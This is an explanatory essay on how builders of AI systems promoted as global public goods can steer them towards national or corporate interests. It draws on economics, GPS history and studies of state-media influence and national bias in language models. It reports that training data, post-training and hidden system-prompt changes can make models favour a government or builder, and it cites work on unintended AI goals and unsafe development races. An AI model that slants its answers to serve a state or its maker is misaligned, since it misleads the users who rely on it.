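# National and corporate interests in AI systems built for global public benefit

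## Public goods, strategic interests and what capture means

Governments and companies that develop advanced AI often present it as a benefit to everyone, especially when it is meant to limit climate change or warn people of disasters. They also have their own interests, and they often keep control of a system after others have started to rely on it. In July 2026, at an AI conference in Shanghai, China gave Djibouti an upgraded version of MAZU, the Chinese weather service's AI-based system for warning of storms and other hazards. City News Service's *China Unveils AI System to Sharpen Global Weather Warnings* (2026) reports that the new terminal forecasts three days ahead and lets staff issue an alert with one click. Early storm warnings can save lives in a port, but a port that plans around one foreign agency's satellites and updates could lose access to them if the two governments fall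 out. Both effects are inferred from how such systems work, not from evidence about Djibouti.

The builder of an AI system, meaning the state or firm that develops and initially controls it, may have many reasons for sharing it, some generous and some not. It is hard to say when the builder's own interests have begun to shape the system at the expense of the people the builder promised to help. Doing so requires a few definitions and a view of who has a claim to benefit.

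### Public goods and club goods

Economists call something a public good if one person can use it without leaving less for others and nobody can easily exclude anyone from it. A stable climate is a clear example. When a power company burns less coal, the climate benefit reaches people who paid nothing for it, and the company cannot withhold it from them.

A club good is something that many people can use at once, but that the owner can stop people from using. Subscription television is an example. An AI model that a builder runs on its own servers and offers through an interface is also a club good. One more user costs the builder little, at least until the servers are full, and the builder can cut off any user at any time.

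AI for the climate provides both club goods and public goods, often within one product. A cyclone prediction model is a club good, but its warning becomes a public good once a radio station broadcasts it. Software that helps a grid operator waste less power is also a club good. The operator keeps the savings on fuel, while everybody benefits from the lower emissions. This mix affects how much harm exclusion does and who bears it. A country that loses its storm warnings bears most of the loss itself, but if it loses its grid software, it emits more, and the rest of the world, including the builder that cut it off, bears part of the damage.

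The term "public good" has a looser meaning in politics than in economics. GZERO Media's *Global researchers sign new pact to make AI a "global public good"* reported that 21 AI researchers and policy specialists signed a declaration at the United Nations in September 2024 that aimed to foster AI as a "global public good". The Chinese government's Belt and Road Portal uses the same phrase to describe what MAZU turns China's experience with disasters into. Economists would call a warning service that users reach through a provider's cloud a club good, however many users the provider admits. A builder can bring a model much closer to being a public good by publishing its trained parameters, known as open weights, because it then has no practical way to take back the copies. Users still need computers to run the model and, for weather, fresh observations.

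### What the builder decides

A builder makes three kinds of decisions. First, it decides what to train the system to do. For a weather model, this includes which regions' records to train on and which errors to penalize most. Second, it decides who may use the system and on what terms, such as the price, the level of detail and what users must provide in return. Third, it decides who can later update the model, change the terms or end the service.

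Control over later changes is easy to overlook because it makes no difference on the day of delivery. Two countries could receive identical forecasts at the same price and still be in very different positions if one has a working copy of the model and the other can only access it through an account.

### The conditions for capture

A strategic interest is a builder's interest in power, security, market position or influence relative to others. Wanting to be the state that others must ask for flood forecasts is a strategic interest, but wanting fewer flood deaths everywhere is not, because it involves no comparison with others. The White House expressed a strategic interest openly in *America's AI Action Plan* (July 2025), which describes a race for "global dominance" in AI.

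Economists speak of regulatory capture when an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. An AI system is captured in a similar sense when three conditions hold: the builder has stated a public purpose for the system, the builder has steered it away from that purpose in a way that favours the builder's own strategic interest, and the stated beneficiaries are worse off than they would have been under a feasible alternative.

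A technology is captured only if its use departs from a stated purpose, so the term does not cover every selfish use of technology. The American plan promises prosperity and security "for the American people", so a system that the government built on those terms and reserved for Americans would not be captured. *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* (Gabriel and Kasirzadeh, 2026) retells the story of the Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons who developed obstetric forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations to protect their business. The secrecy led to deaths, but it was not capture, because the family could hardly have announced a public purpose for an instrument whose existence it was hiding.

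A purpose can also be too vague for anyone to tell whether a builder has departed from it. *AI for the Common Good?!* (2018) examined several well-known statements of principle and found that their wording ranged from a demand that large internet companies should not take all the benefits to a demand that literally everyone should gain. The statements left open how to divide the benefits and what to do when ideals conflict. A builder that has promised only to benefit humanity can cite almost any satisfied user as proof, whereas outsiders can check whether a builder has kept a promise to provide free flood forecasts to every low-income coastal country.

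Most real disputes will probably be about the comparison with a feasible alternative. The useful comparison is with a version that the builder could have supplied with the same technology at roughly the same cost. Comparing a gift with having no warning system would rule out capture, since nearly any gift is an improvement, and comparing it with a perfect system would make every gift count as capture. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's other historical example shows what a feasible alternative can look like. In 1959 Nils Bohlin, an engineer at Volvo, invented the three-point seat belt, and the company let other manufacturers use the patent without paying royalties. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite estimates that the design has saved 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone. Suppose Volvo had announced the belt as a gift to all drivers and then licensed it only to manufacturers that bought Volvo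 engines. Many drivers would still have been safer than before, but Volvo would have captured the invention, because free licensing was available and would have protected more people.

### Mutual benefit, incompetence and unintended goals

A builder can gain from sharing an AI system without capturing it. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, lists several strategic reasons for sharing. Wider access to American technology could secure market share against China and build support for American approaches to governance. A state could also offer access as a reward for adopting common safety standards. The recipient may benefit greatly from such an arrangement. It becomes capture if the terms that secure the builder's advantage make the service worse than it needed to be, for instance by forbidding a national weather office to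 combine the builder's forecasts with a rival supplier's data.

Incompetence also causes losses, but without a matching gain for the builder. A model may forecast badly over a region because the region has few weather stations. Motives are hard to observe, so the pattern of errors is often a better guide. Scattered failures suggest poor work, but failures that repeatedly benefit the builder need another explanation. An accidental flaw can also become deliberate if the builder learns that it works in its favour and leaves it in place when it could cheaply repair it.

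A different problem arises when a model pursues goals that its builder never intended. *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003) distinguishes this from selfish design in its discussion of superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human minds in practically every field. The creators of a superintelligence might decide to make it serve only themselves, or well-meaning programmers might make a mistake in its goals and end up with a machine that turns the earth into paperclip factories. Nobody wants the paperclip outcome, whereas capture gives the builder what it wants and leaves others worse off. Better techniques for making AI follow its builder's intentions would reduce the danger of unintended goals, but they would not prevent capture and could make it easier.

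### Who has a claim to benefit

A public promise gives its beneficiaries a claim, but some philosophers hold that people can have a claim without one. Iason Gabriel, who works at the AI builder Google DeepMind, and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a strong version of this view in July 2026, arguing that everyone has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They count technology as advanced if it changes many aspects of life and can be expected to create enormous value. People benefit materially when they get goods or services they are actually in a position to enjoy, not just a theoretical opportunity. The claim is separate from any right to a say in how others govern the technology.

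Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments. The human rights and essential goods argument starts from what people need for a minimally decent life. The argument from global benefit and squandered potential is that it is wrong to forgo an immense good when providing it requires comparatively little sacrifice. The global circumstances of birth argument is that it is unfair for birthplace to decide a person's prospects. The global tree of knowledge argument is based on what inventors owe to the common stock of knowledge, and the global economic institutions argument is based on what justice requires of a coercive world economy.

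The tree of knowledge argument applies most directly to AI builders. Scientific knowledge is a public good that generations of people have accumulated and no single firm or nation could have produced. Builders are turning it into a club good, whose benefits can be restricted to certain users. Yet those who draw on this knowledge join a shared practice, one norm of which is that they should contribute something back. Building a modern AI system today also depends on schools, power grids, public data and minerals mined in distant countries. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that everyone who contributes to such an effort should benefit from it, and they doubt that wages and taxes already compensate contributors fairly.

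The main objection comes from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick, who argued in 1974 that people who passively benefit from a public good do not normally owe anything for it, even if someone later asks them to pay. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers are not passive, because they gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and train commercial systems on it. This seems a good argument that developers owe a debt, but it does less to show that they owe it to everyone, including fishers on remote islands who may have contributed nothing to AI. On that point, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's reply is mainly practical. Nobody can trace the contributions person by person, so they argue that wide sharing is the best way to honour them. That supports a presumption in favour of sharing with all, but it leaves open how much each person should receive.

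Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that those who invest money and effort may deserve a larger return, but they reject a right to exclusive benefit. Their standard is of limited help with dependence, because a country that receives excellent forecasts from a system another state can switch off still has its material benefit, at least for now. They briefly suggest that wide access to technology can stop some parties from imposing their will on others, but this is not one of their five arguments.

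In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom proposed a related standard, the "common good principle", which holds that people should develop superintelligence only for all of humanity's benefit and in the service of widely shared ethical ideals. The reading-group guide *Superintelligence 28* explains that he favoured stating the principle early because parties find it easier to agree before they know who will gain most. The Future of Life Institute's 2017 *AI Principles* included a version that added the words "rather than one state or organization".

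In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) later gave further reasons for sharing the gains from AI. They argued that if superintelligence could destroy humanity, a girl in an Azerbaijani village who has never heard of AI bears part of the risk, so fairness requires that she also get part of the gains. They also argued that sharing would become cheap, calculating that once the world economy had grown 50- to 75-fold, 5 per cent of its output would pay everyone on earth $40,000 a year. Neither argument applies easily to weather models and other ordinary climate tools, which neither threaten human survival nor produce such wealth, so the case for sharing them has to rest on other grounds.

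A participant in the reading group raised a more practical doubt, that everyone would support the principle beforehand but a party that had pulled ahead would be unlikely to share, least of all with its rivals. The principle lacks a credible commitment, a promise that others have reason to believe because breaking it would be impossible, costly or quickly detected. A builder that has published a model's weights cannot recall them. One that breaks a contract with heavy penalties has to pay them, and one that opens its usage records to inspectors cannot cheat for long without their noticing. A sentence in a company charter may provide none of these safeguards.

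### The case for national priority

Many people think a government should put its own citizens first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Global Justice* (2015) describes the nationalist argument that nations give people attachment, identity and meaning, and that membership brings special obligations. In *Reasonable partiality towards compatriots* (2005), Miller defends a version in which national ties have value in themselves and sustain shared projects such as democracy and social justice. He treats conflicts between justice at home and fairness abroad as dilemmas that no simple rule can settle. On this view, a government that has spent its taxpayers' money on AI can have good reason to serve them before anyone else.

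Goodin (1988), in *What is so special about our fellow countrymen?*, defended a weaker priority for compatriots on different grounds. He argued that duties to compatriots are really general duties to human beings, and that assigning each state its own population is an effective way to fulfil them, much as lifeguards each watch one stretch of beach. This division of labour does not excuse states from helping people it leaves without a protector, such as refugees. People whose government cannot afford a forecasting service are arguably similarly unprotected against storms.

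Cosmopolitans object to giving nationality this much weight because they hold that every person's interests count equally. The cosmopolitan Thomas Pogge argues that people who design or run global rules and organisations should set national loyalties aside while they do so. That would apply to a state that offers its warning system as part of a United Nations programme, as China does with MAZU.

The two camps are probably closest on life-saving warnings. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think that AI is not yet necessary for securing most human rights, but they name the anticipation of extreme weather as a possible exception, and few defenders of national priority would let foreigners drown to save a trivial sum. The camps disagree more about tools that mainly make industry more competitive. Even there, the case for national priority mostly supports a government that openly keeps a system for its own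 people. It supports a government that announces a system for the world and then favours itself much less, because other countries may have relied on the announcement and abandoned their own plans.

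## Why the builder's interest departs from the public benefit

A builder that shares an AI system usually bears the whole cost of sharing but receives only part of the benefit. That alone can lead a builder with no ill will to keep a useful system to itself. A small model shows when this happens, using illustrative numbers that do not describe any real system.

### The decision to share

A builder with one unit of AI capacity, such as a month's work by a large cluster of chips, can put it to public use, for instance by producing flood forecasts that anyone may read, or use it exclusively, for instance on a product that only the builder controls. Public use creates a benefit G for the whole world, and the builder receives a share s of it. Exclusive use gives the builder a gain A and gives others nothing. A self-interested builder chooses public use only if sG is greater than A, so its share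 must exceed A/G.

Let G be 100 and A be 10, so the threshold is 10 per cent. A builder with a share of 5 per cent would get 5 from public use and 10 from exclusive use, so it keeps the capacity to itself. Compared with public use, the builder gains 5, everyone else loses 95, and the world as a whole loses 90. A builder with a share of 15 per cent would get 15 from public use, so self-interest alone leads it to provide the public good, and others gain 85.

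Governments and companies are likely to capture different shares of the benefit. A government can count the homes that its own citizens save from a flood, while a company can count only the revenue or goodwill that eventually reaches it, and a free forecast may bring in very little of either. The company can raise its share by charging for access, but the forecast then becomes a club good, unavailable to users who cannot pay.

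In principle, the other beneficiaries could pay the builder to share. In the 5 per cent case they stand to gain 95, and any payment above 5 would persuade the builder. But each of them would receive the forecasts whether or not it contributed, so each has a reason to let the others pay.

### Why large states carry more of the cost

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, worked out how this temptation affects groups of states. They treated an alliance's defence as a public good for its members. Each member buys defence until one more unit is worth no more to it than the unit costs, ignoring what that unit is worth to its allies. In their example, Big Atlantis values defence more than its ally Little Atlantis and buys more of it. This gives Little Atlantis more protection than it would have bought alone, so it buys none. The split is less extreme if heavy spending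 makes Big Atlantis more reluctant to spend further, but its share of the cost still exceeds its share of the benefits. The alliance also ends up with too little defence, because the best level would take into account what defence is worth to every member.

The sharing model has the same two implications. The state with the largest share of the benefit is the most likely to pass the threshold, but even that state shares less than would be best for the world. Suppose the 15 per cent builder has a second unit of capacity, whose exclusive use is worth 40. Sharing that unit as well would make the world 60 better off, but the builder would receive only 15 from doing so, so it keeps the unit for itself.

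Olson and Zeckhauser tested the theory on 1964 figures for 14 members of NATO. Larger economies tended to spend a larger percentage of their income on defence, with a rank correlation of 0.49. The United States spent 9.0 per cent and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. Portugal, the second-smallest economy, spent 7.7 per cent, but it was also using its forces against an independence movement in Angola, which had nothing to do with the alliance. Zeckhauser later pointed to a similar pattern in OPEC, the oil producers' cartel, where Saudi Arabia had to cut production disproportionately to keep the price high for all members.

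A correlation across 14 countries is modest evidence, but another result strengthens it. NATO members had agreed in advance what percentage each would pay of any addition to common pipelines and supply depots. For this spending the pattern reversed, and the smaller economies paid a larger percentage of their income (a correlation of -0.54). Some of the reversal may have occurred because the facilities stood in continental Europe and eventually came to belong to the host countries. Still, Olson and Zeckhauser had predicted that sharing the cost of each addition would change what was in a nation's interest. The sharing model is consistent with this. If every beneficiary paid the same percentage of the cost as it received of the benefit, the builder that receives 5 per cent of the benefit would bear only 0.5 of the forgone 10 and would gain 5.

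### By-products that only the builder enjoys

Sharing may also bring the builder something that nobody else gets. In *Easy Riders, Joint Production, and Public Goods*, Cornes and Sandler (1984) analysed activities that yield both a private and a public product, as when an army deters an alliance's common enemy and also serves its own government's purposes. An AI builder that runs a free flood service might similarly gain useful data or new customers for its other products. If this by-product is worth b to the builder, the builder shares whenever sG + b exceeds A. The 5 per cent builder would therefore share if the by-product were worth more than 5.

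By-products can also change how states respond to each other. In the simplest theory, a state contributes less when others contribute more. Cornes and Sandler showed that it may instead contribute more if the private and public products are complements, meaning that having more of one makes the other more valuable. They cite tests by Murdoch and Sandler on nine NATO members. After 1973 the alliance planned to meet an attack with conventional forces first and nuclear weapons later, which made the two more useful together. The tests supported the prediction that European allies would become less inclined to cut their own spending when others raised theirs. The same may be true of climate policy. *The Private Provision of International Impure Public Goods* cites a game-theoretic study by Pittel and Rübbelke in which greenhouse gas negotiations turned out better once countries also counted the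 cleaner local air they would get.

By-products make the builder more likely to share, but also give it a reason to alter what it shares. Olson and Zeckhauser observed that donors often concentrated foreign aid on their own past or present colonies. Their private interest increased the amount of aid and influenced where it went.

Suppose the 5 per cent builder can choose between two versions of its flood service. An open version creates a world benefit of 100 and a by-product of 6, so the builder gains 11. A version that works only on the builder's own cloud creates a world benefit of 80 and a by-product of 9, so the builder gains 13. Both give the builder more than the 10 it would get from exclusive use, but it prefers the second, which leaves everyone else with 76 instead of 95. If the builder had announced the service as a gift to the world, choosing the second version would be capture,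 because it could have supplied the open one and still gained more than from exclusive use.

### When others' gains count as losses

So far the builder has been indifferent to what others gain, but a builder competing for power may count their gains as a loss to itself. Let r be the weight it gives those gains, so that sharing is worth sG - r(1 - s)G. Suppose first that exclusive use is worth nothing, so A is zero. With a share of 5 per cent, the builder gains 5 and others gain 95, so it refuses to share once r exceeds 5/95, or about 0.053. At that point it is giving up about five cents to stop others from gaining a dollar. A builder with a 15 per cent share would refuse only once r passed about 0.18. If exclusive use were worth 10 to that builder, it would refuse once r passed about 0.059.

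Around 1990, a central dispute in the study of international relations was whether states think like this. Joseph Grieco's *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) defended the realist view that states may refuse deals that would benefit both sides, because they have no higher authority to protect them and worry that a partner will turn a larger gain into greater power. In Grieco's formula, a state's utility is its own payoff minus k times the amount by which its partner's payoff exceeds its own. The gap in the example above is 90, so a state following this formula would refuse costless sharing once k passed about 0.056, almost the same threshold.

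In *Neo-institutional realism* (1992), Lieshout found that the formula does not always match Grieco's claims. If a state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, the utility is 25 - 0.7 × 35 = 0.5, so the state cooperates, although Grieco had argued that it would decline when its partner gained more. Lieshout also objected that Grieco neglected what happens if the states do not cooperate. A state facing destruction by a common enemy will accept an ally that gains more from the alliance than it does. A builder badly exposed to climate change would have a similar reason to tolerate others' larger gains.

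Two formal models narrowed the realist claim further. *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (Snidal, 1991) showed that concern for relative gains impedes cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more. *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (Powell, 1991) traced the concern to the constraints states face rather than their preferences. On that account, r can change even if a state's preferences do not, for instance when a rival becomes better able to turn economic gains into a military threat. Grieco, Powell and Snidal still disagreed in a later exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (1993). Grieco thought that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument, and Snidal answered with a further proof that his result did not depend on them.

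Snidal's position is probably close to the truth for AI. The important qualification is that few builders lead the field, and the rivalry between the United States and China resembles the two-state case. But most of the people who need flood warnings live in countries that threaten neither. Suppose that 20 of the 95 goes to a rival and that the builder objects only to the rival's gain. It will then share freely until r passes 0.25. If it can cut off the rival without losing any of its own 5, it will do so at any r above zero, and the remaining countries will still receive 75. Rivalry therefore gives a builder more reason to choose its users than to refuse everyone, and choosing users is easy when the model runs on the builder's own servers.

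### Racing to be first

Rivalry can also affect how carefully builders work. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between n teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works; otherwise, the AI causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 - e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

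In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety level by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth e times the safety level, where e is the enmity between teams. But with n teams, it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now runs an extra risk of x. The two effects balance when the safety level is μ/(en), capped at 1, so more teams and more enmity both reduce safety.

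Setting μ to 1 means that the largest possible difference in skill counts for as much as dropping every precaution. The formulas then give these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | All teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
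| Five teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving the enmity between teams reduces the risk in every case. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the risk rises when teams know more about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to cut corners.

The model assumes that the first AI will be so powerful that coming second hardly matters, which is not true of weather forecasting. A builder that believes it is in such a race will be less willing to share because the belief raises A, the value it puts on keeping its chips and engineers for itself. If A rises from 10 to 20, the 15 per cent builder stops sharing, even though the public benefit is as large as before. Sharing may also affect the race, since Armstrong and colleagues suggest that sharing technologies and merging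 projects could reduce enmity.

### GPS and the case for self-interested generosity

The best argument against this pessimism is that dominant states have supplied public goods to the world because doing so served their own interests. The US Department of Defense, for example, developed the Global Positioning System (GPS) for military use. Its 24 satellites broadcast signals from which a receiver can work out its position anywhere on earth, and an additional receiver does not reduce the service available to others. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Neal Lane* (2000), the system cost about $500 million a year to sustain and modernize, and foreign users paid nothing for the signal.

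For years the United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate, through a feature called Selective Availability, and kept the best accuracy for its own forces and others it chose. Civilian positions could be wrong by about 100 metres. When the government switched the feature off at midnight on 1 May 2000, the error fell to between 10 and 20 metres for civilian users worldwide, on the receivers they already owned.

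The sharing model explains the timing well. Degrading the signal had military value because an enemy could use an accurate one to guide weapons against American forces. By early 2000 the Pentagon had shown that it could deny GPS within a chosen region, and Arthur Money, an assistant secretary of defense, told reporters that the government would not have ended the degradation without that ability. Clinton's *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000) cited assessments that the change would have minimal impact on national security, which in the model means that A had fallen almost to zero.

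Meanwhile the American share of the public benefit was becoming more valuable. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) reported more than 4 million users and projected that the market for GPS applications would grow from $8 billion to over $16 billion within three years. At the briefing James Baker, who ran the US weather and ocean agency, said that the government wanted American business to have an opportunity in this market. Officials denied that foreign systems or an international radio conference the following week had prompted the decision. Their statements about their own motives are limited evidence, but the order of events supports them, because the public received the better signal soon after the military gained the ability to deny GPS signals in a particular region.

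The US government also kept the undegraded GPS signal available to civilians. Its history of the feature that had degraded the signal, *Selective Availability*, reproduces a notice issued six days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, which confirmed that the degradation had not returned. In 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature. Foreign sailors, farmers and ambulance crews benefited whatever the government's reasons were. A state with a large economy and a large AI industry could find it worthwhile to supply free storm forecasts for much the same reasons.

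GPS is a less reassuring precedent on control. The United States gave up a crude way of holding back the signal only once it had a more precise one, and users in a war zone could still lose the service. The civilian signal was also a by-product of satellites that the armed forces needed anyway. An AI model on a builder's servers, by contrast, uses computing power for every request, and the builder can tell its users apart. The precedent therefore applies better to broadcast warnings and open weights than to access through an account.

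Dominance does not guarantee broad sharing either. In a model of repeated cooperation by Randall Stone and his co-authors, a large leading state forms a narrower coalition than a smaller leading state does, and each member contributes more.

### Politics, motives and reputation

The sharing model assumes that the builder has a single view of its interests, but no government or company does. The GPS decision followed a 14-month review involving all four armed services and several intelligence agencies, and the departments of State, Transportation and Commerce also had a say. A defence ministry tends to notice A, and a commerce ministry sG. The outcome may depend on which of them makes the final decision, and a change of government can reverse it even if the technology stays the same.

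The model also leaves out sincere concern for others, which is easy to add by counting others' gains as a benefit to the builder. The 5 per cent builder loses 5 by sharing and others gain 95, so it will share if it gives their gains a weight of more than about 0.053. A little goodwill can therefore lead a builder to share at a loss, just as a little rivalry can stop it from sharing when it would lose nothing. A builder's behaviour is thus hard to predict from its material interests alone, at least when the sacrifice is small.

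Finally, the model covers a single decision, whereas real builders deal with the same countries for decades. A builder that shares reliably may win allies and customers later, and the 5 per cent builder will share if it expects this goodwill to be worth more than 5. But goodwill depends on what recipients can see, and a builder may earn much of it at the signing ceremony, before anyone has checked how good the forecasts are.

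## How a builder's interests enter what a model is trained to do

A builder can steer a system long before it has any users, because the builder makes most of the choices in training. These include the quantity that training should improve, the data the model learns from and how the finished model should answer people. Governments may add requirements. Corporate or national interests can influence any of these choices and requirements, often without anyone intending it.

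### The target

Training adjusts a model's parameters to reduce the loss, a number that measures how badly the model performs. Somebody has to decide which errors count towards the loss and how heavily. In a company, engineers and product managers usually decide, and they are likely to think first of paying customers.

Suppose a company builds a rainfall forecasting tool for a country with one large port city and a wide area of unirrigated farmland. Insurers want to know the chance of extreme downpours over insured buildings. Farmers want to know when the rains will start and whether a dry spell will follow planting. The company trains two versions of the tool and measures their errors. Version A has an error of 2 in the city and 6 on the farmland, while version B has an error of 3 in both.

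If the company weights errors by the value of insured property, 95 per cent of which is in the city, version A's weighted average error is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 6 = 2.2, which is lower than version B's 3. If it weights errors by the number of people who depend on the forecast, 70 per cent of whom farm, version A's weighted average error is 0.3 × 2 + 0.7 × 6 = 4.8, which is higher than version B's.

These numbers are invented, but the example shows that a company can favor insurers without anyone wishing farmers harm. Insurers may simply have paid for the work and supplied the claims records that the company used to check it. Choosing version A is ordinary business if the company sells the tool as an insurance product. But if it announced a tool for the country's farmers and chose version A because insurers pay better, it has captured the tool, since version B was available at the same cost.

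A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, is first trained to predict the next word of existing text. This target doesn't obviously benefit anyone in particular, so the choice of text matters more. Most research on national bias in AI concerns language models, which are relevant to climate services that use them to draft advisories or answer officials' questions.

### The training data

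Developers choose which collections of text to train on, but they rely heavily on text that is free to copy from the web, so anyone who publishes enough of it has some influence over the resulting model. Governments that control their national media publish a great deal. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces this influence through six studies, five of them about China.

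They began with about 730,000 Chinese articles that the state had scripted or selected, and searched for overlapping passages in CulturaX, an open training dataset drawn largely from web crawls. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents (1.64 per cent) matched, 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share that matched ranged from 3 to 24 per cent. Only 12 per cent of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the text had spread elsewhere before the crawlers collected it.

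Commercial developers do not publish their training data, so the second study looked for traces of it. The researchers gave models the first ten words of 20-word phrases typical of the state articles, and the models completed between 3 and almost 10 per cent of them. This rate was at least as high as for phrases typical of ordinary Chinese web text.

The third study tested cause and effect. Waight and colleagues took Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta with little Chinese in its training data, and trained it further on different sets of Chinese documents. After training on 6,400 scripted articles, it gave a more favourable answer about China's government than the original model almost 80 per cent of the time when asked in Chinese. Other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates had a weaker effect, as did random web text. When asked whether China is an autocracy,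 the original model answered that it was, but after training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China was a democracy.

Two further studies compared commercial models' answers to the same questions in Chinese and English. Nine research assistants, who did not know which answer was which, judged GPT-3.5's Chinese answer more favourable to China's government 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions about other subjects, their judgments split about evenly. The pattern also appeared with questions that people had typed into ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites.

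The last study covered 37 countries, each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of its language. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to describe a government more favourably in the national language than in English if the country had little press freedom. This result is a correlation, and countries without a free press differ from others in many ways, but the Llama experiment makes the proposed mechanism more believable. Solomon Messing, a co-author, later repeated the audits on newer models and found a correlation of -0.89 across 38 countries between press freedom and the extra favourability in the national language.

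State media can also reach answers after training, when a chatbot searches the web. *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026) examined which national news outlets AI systems cited to users in 16 countries. State-controlled outlets received 16.7 per cent of these citations for questions in the country's own language and 6.0 per cent for questions in English. The problem may be worst in languages with little other text online. According to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), state media make up as much as 17.8 per cent of web data in Uyghur.

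In most of these cases, the government that benefits did not build the model. OpenAI and Anthropic have no evident interest in flattering the Chinese Communist Party, and Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been unintentional, so this is not capture in the sense of a builder steering its own system. But a state that both controls its media and sponsors AI could get a favourable model without instructing its developers, and it now has a reason to publish more.

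### Post-training

This first stage produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, the developer turns it into a chat model using example answers and ratings of which answers are better. The developer chooses the people who write and rate these answers and the guidance they follow. Raters who share a nationality may share assumptions about which country is usually in the right, even if nobody has asked them to favour that country.

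In *It's the Humans, Not the Data* (2026), Bladon and Bent tried to separate the two stages by comparing base and chat versions of seven small open-weight models, three from Western companies and four from Chinese ones. They wrote 79 short scenarios about disputes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's aircraft, and filled in the names of 28 pairs of countries. The models had to choose, in English, French and Chinese, which country had acted more justifiably. Bladon and Bent also swapped the order of the countries and asked which had acted less justifiably. Their main analysis kept the 31 scenarios in which most models' answers flipped as they should.

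The largest change was in Qwen 2.5, from the Chinese company Alibaba. In English, the base model's odds of siding with China were about 0.86 to 1, not significantly different from even, while the chat model's were about 18 to 1. Among invented countries, Qwen also rated the Chinese-sounding Zhaodong highest and the English-sounding Bretherland lowest. An instruction to be neutral reduced the preference but did not remove it.

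Post-training moved six of the seven models in the direction their developers' location would suggest. The exception was Yi, from the Chinese company 01.AI, which moved slightly against China. Six out of seven is weak evidence, since seven coin tosses would produce a split at least that lopsided one time in eight. A test that also considered the size of each change gave a p-value of 0.032, but Qwen accounts for much of the total change and was the only Chinese model to end up clearly favouring China.

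A shift towards the maker's side also does not necessarily mean that a model came to favour its maker's country, because Bladon and Bent scored all seven models on how they treated China. A Western model counted as moving towards its maker's side if it became less favourable to China, whether or not it became more favourable to its own country. After post-training, the French model, Mistral, disfavoured France when the prompts were in English and favoured it only when they were in French. Even this contrast is uncertain, because Mistral often put little probability on either permitted answer, especially in English.

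Bladon and Bent conclude that the bias originates in post-training, which seems to contradict Waight and colleagues. Both could be right. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that base models may have leanings that a multiple-choice question fails to bring out, and their scenarios deliberately left out Taiwan, Tiananmen and other subjects on which Chinese state media are most insistent. Waight and colleagues put each of their Llama models through standard English post-training, and the effect of the scripted news remained. Neither team can establish intent, because companies do not disclose enough about post-training to show whether Alibaba wanted a model that sides with China or got one as a side effect of training it to be agreeable to its customers.

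### Written rules for behaviour

Several developers publish rules, written by their own staff, for how their models should behave. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) notes that Anthropic's rules say its models should not help to concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI's say its models should not erode civic participation. A developer can use such rules to guide post-training, or put shorter instructions in a system prompt, the text that a chatbot receives before the user's question.

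Instructions of the second kind are quick to change and hard for users to see. According to Waight and colleagues, Elon Musk's company xAI acknowledged that a change to the software behind its chatbot Grok had steered it towards a particular political topic. A builder could promote its own products or its government's positions in the same way.

Public rules at least give outsiders something to compare with the model's behaviour, but a rule can sound impartial and still favour someone. For example, a rule might require a flood service to describe places neutrally. Russian media describe occupied parts of Ukraine according to who controls them, while Ukrainian media go by internationally recognised borders. Whoever writes the rule has to choose one of these descriptions for the service's maps, and either will look partisan to one government.

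### Legal requirements on content

In China the state regulates what models may tell the public. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, describe the country's rules for generative AI as an extension of its wider censorship, under which companies must restrict politically sensitive content. The main rules are the Interim Measures, which the country's internet regulator issued in 2023. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, quote the requirement that AI systems align with "socialist core values". The measures also prohibit output that harms the nation's image. They apply to services for the public in mainland China.

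Older laws support these rules. According to *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 and provisions from 2020 require companies to filter content and penalise those that do not. They forbid content that "incites subversion of state power" or "endangers national security". The rules were still in force when Pan and Xu described them in 2026.

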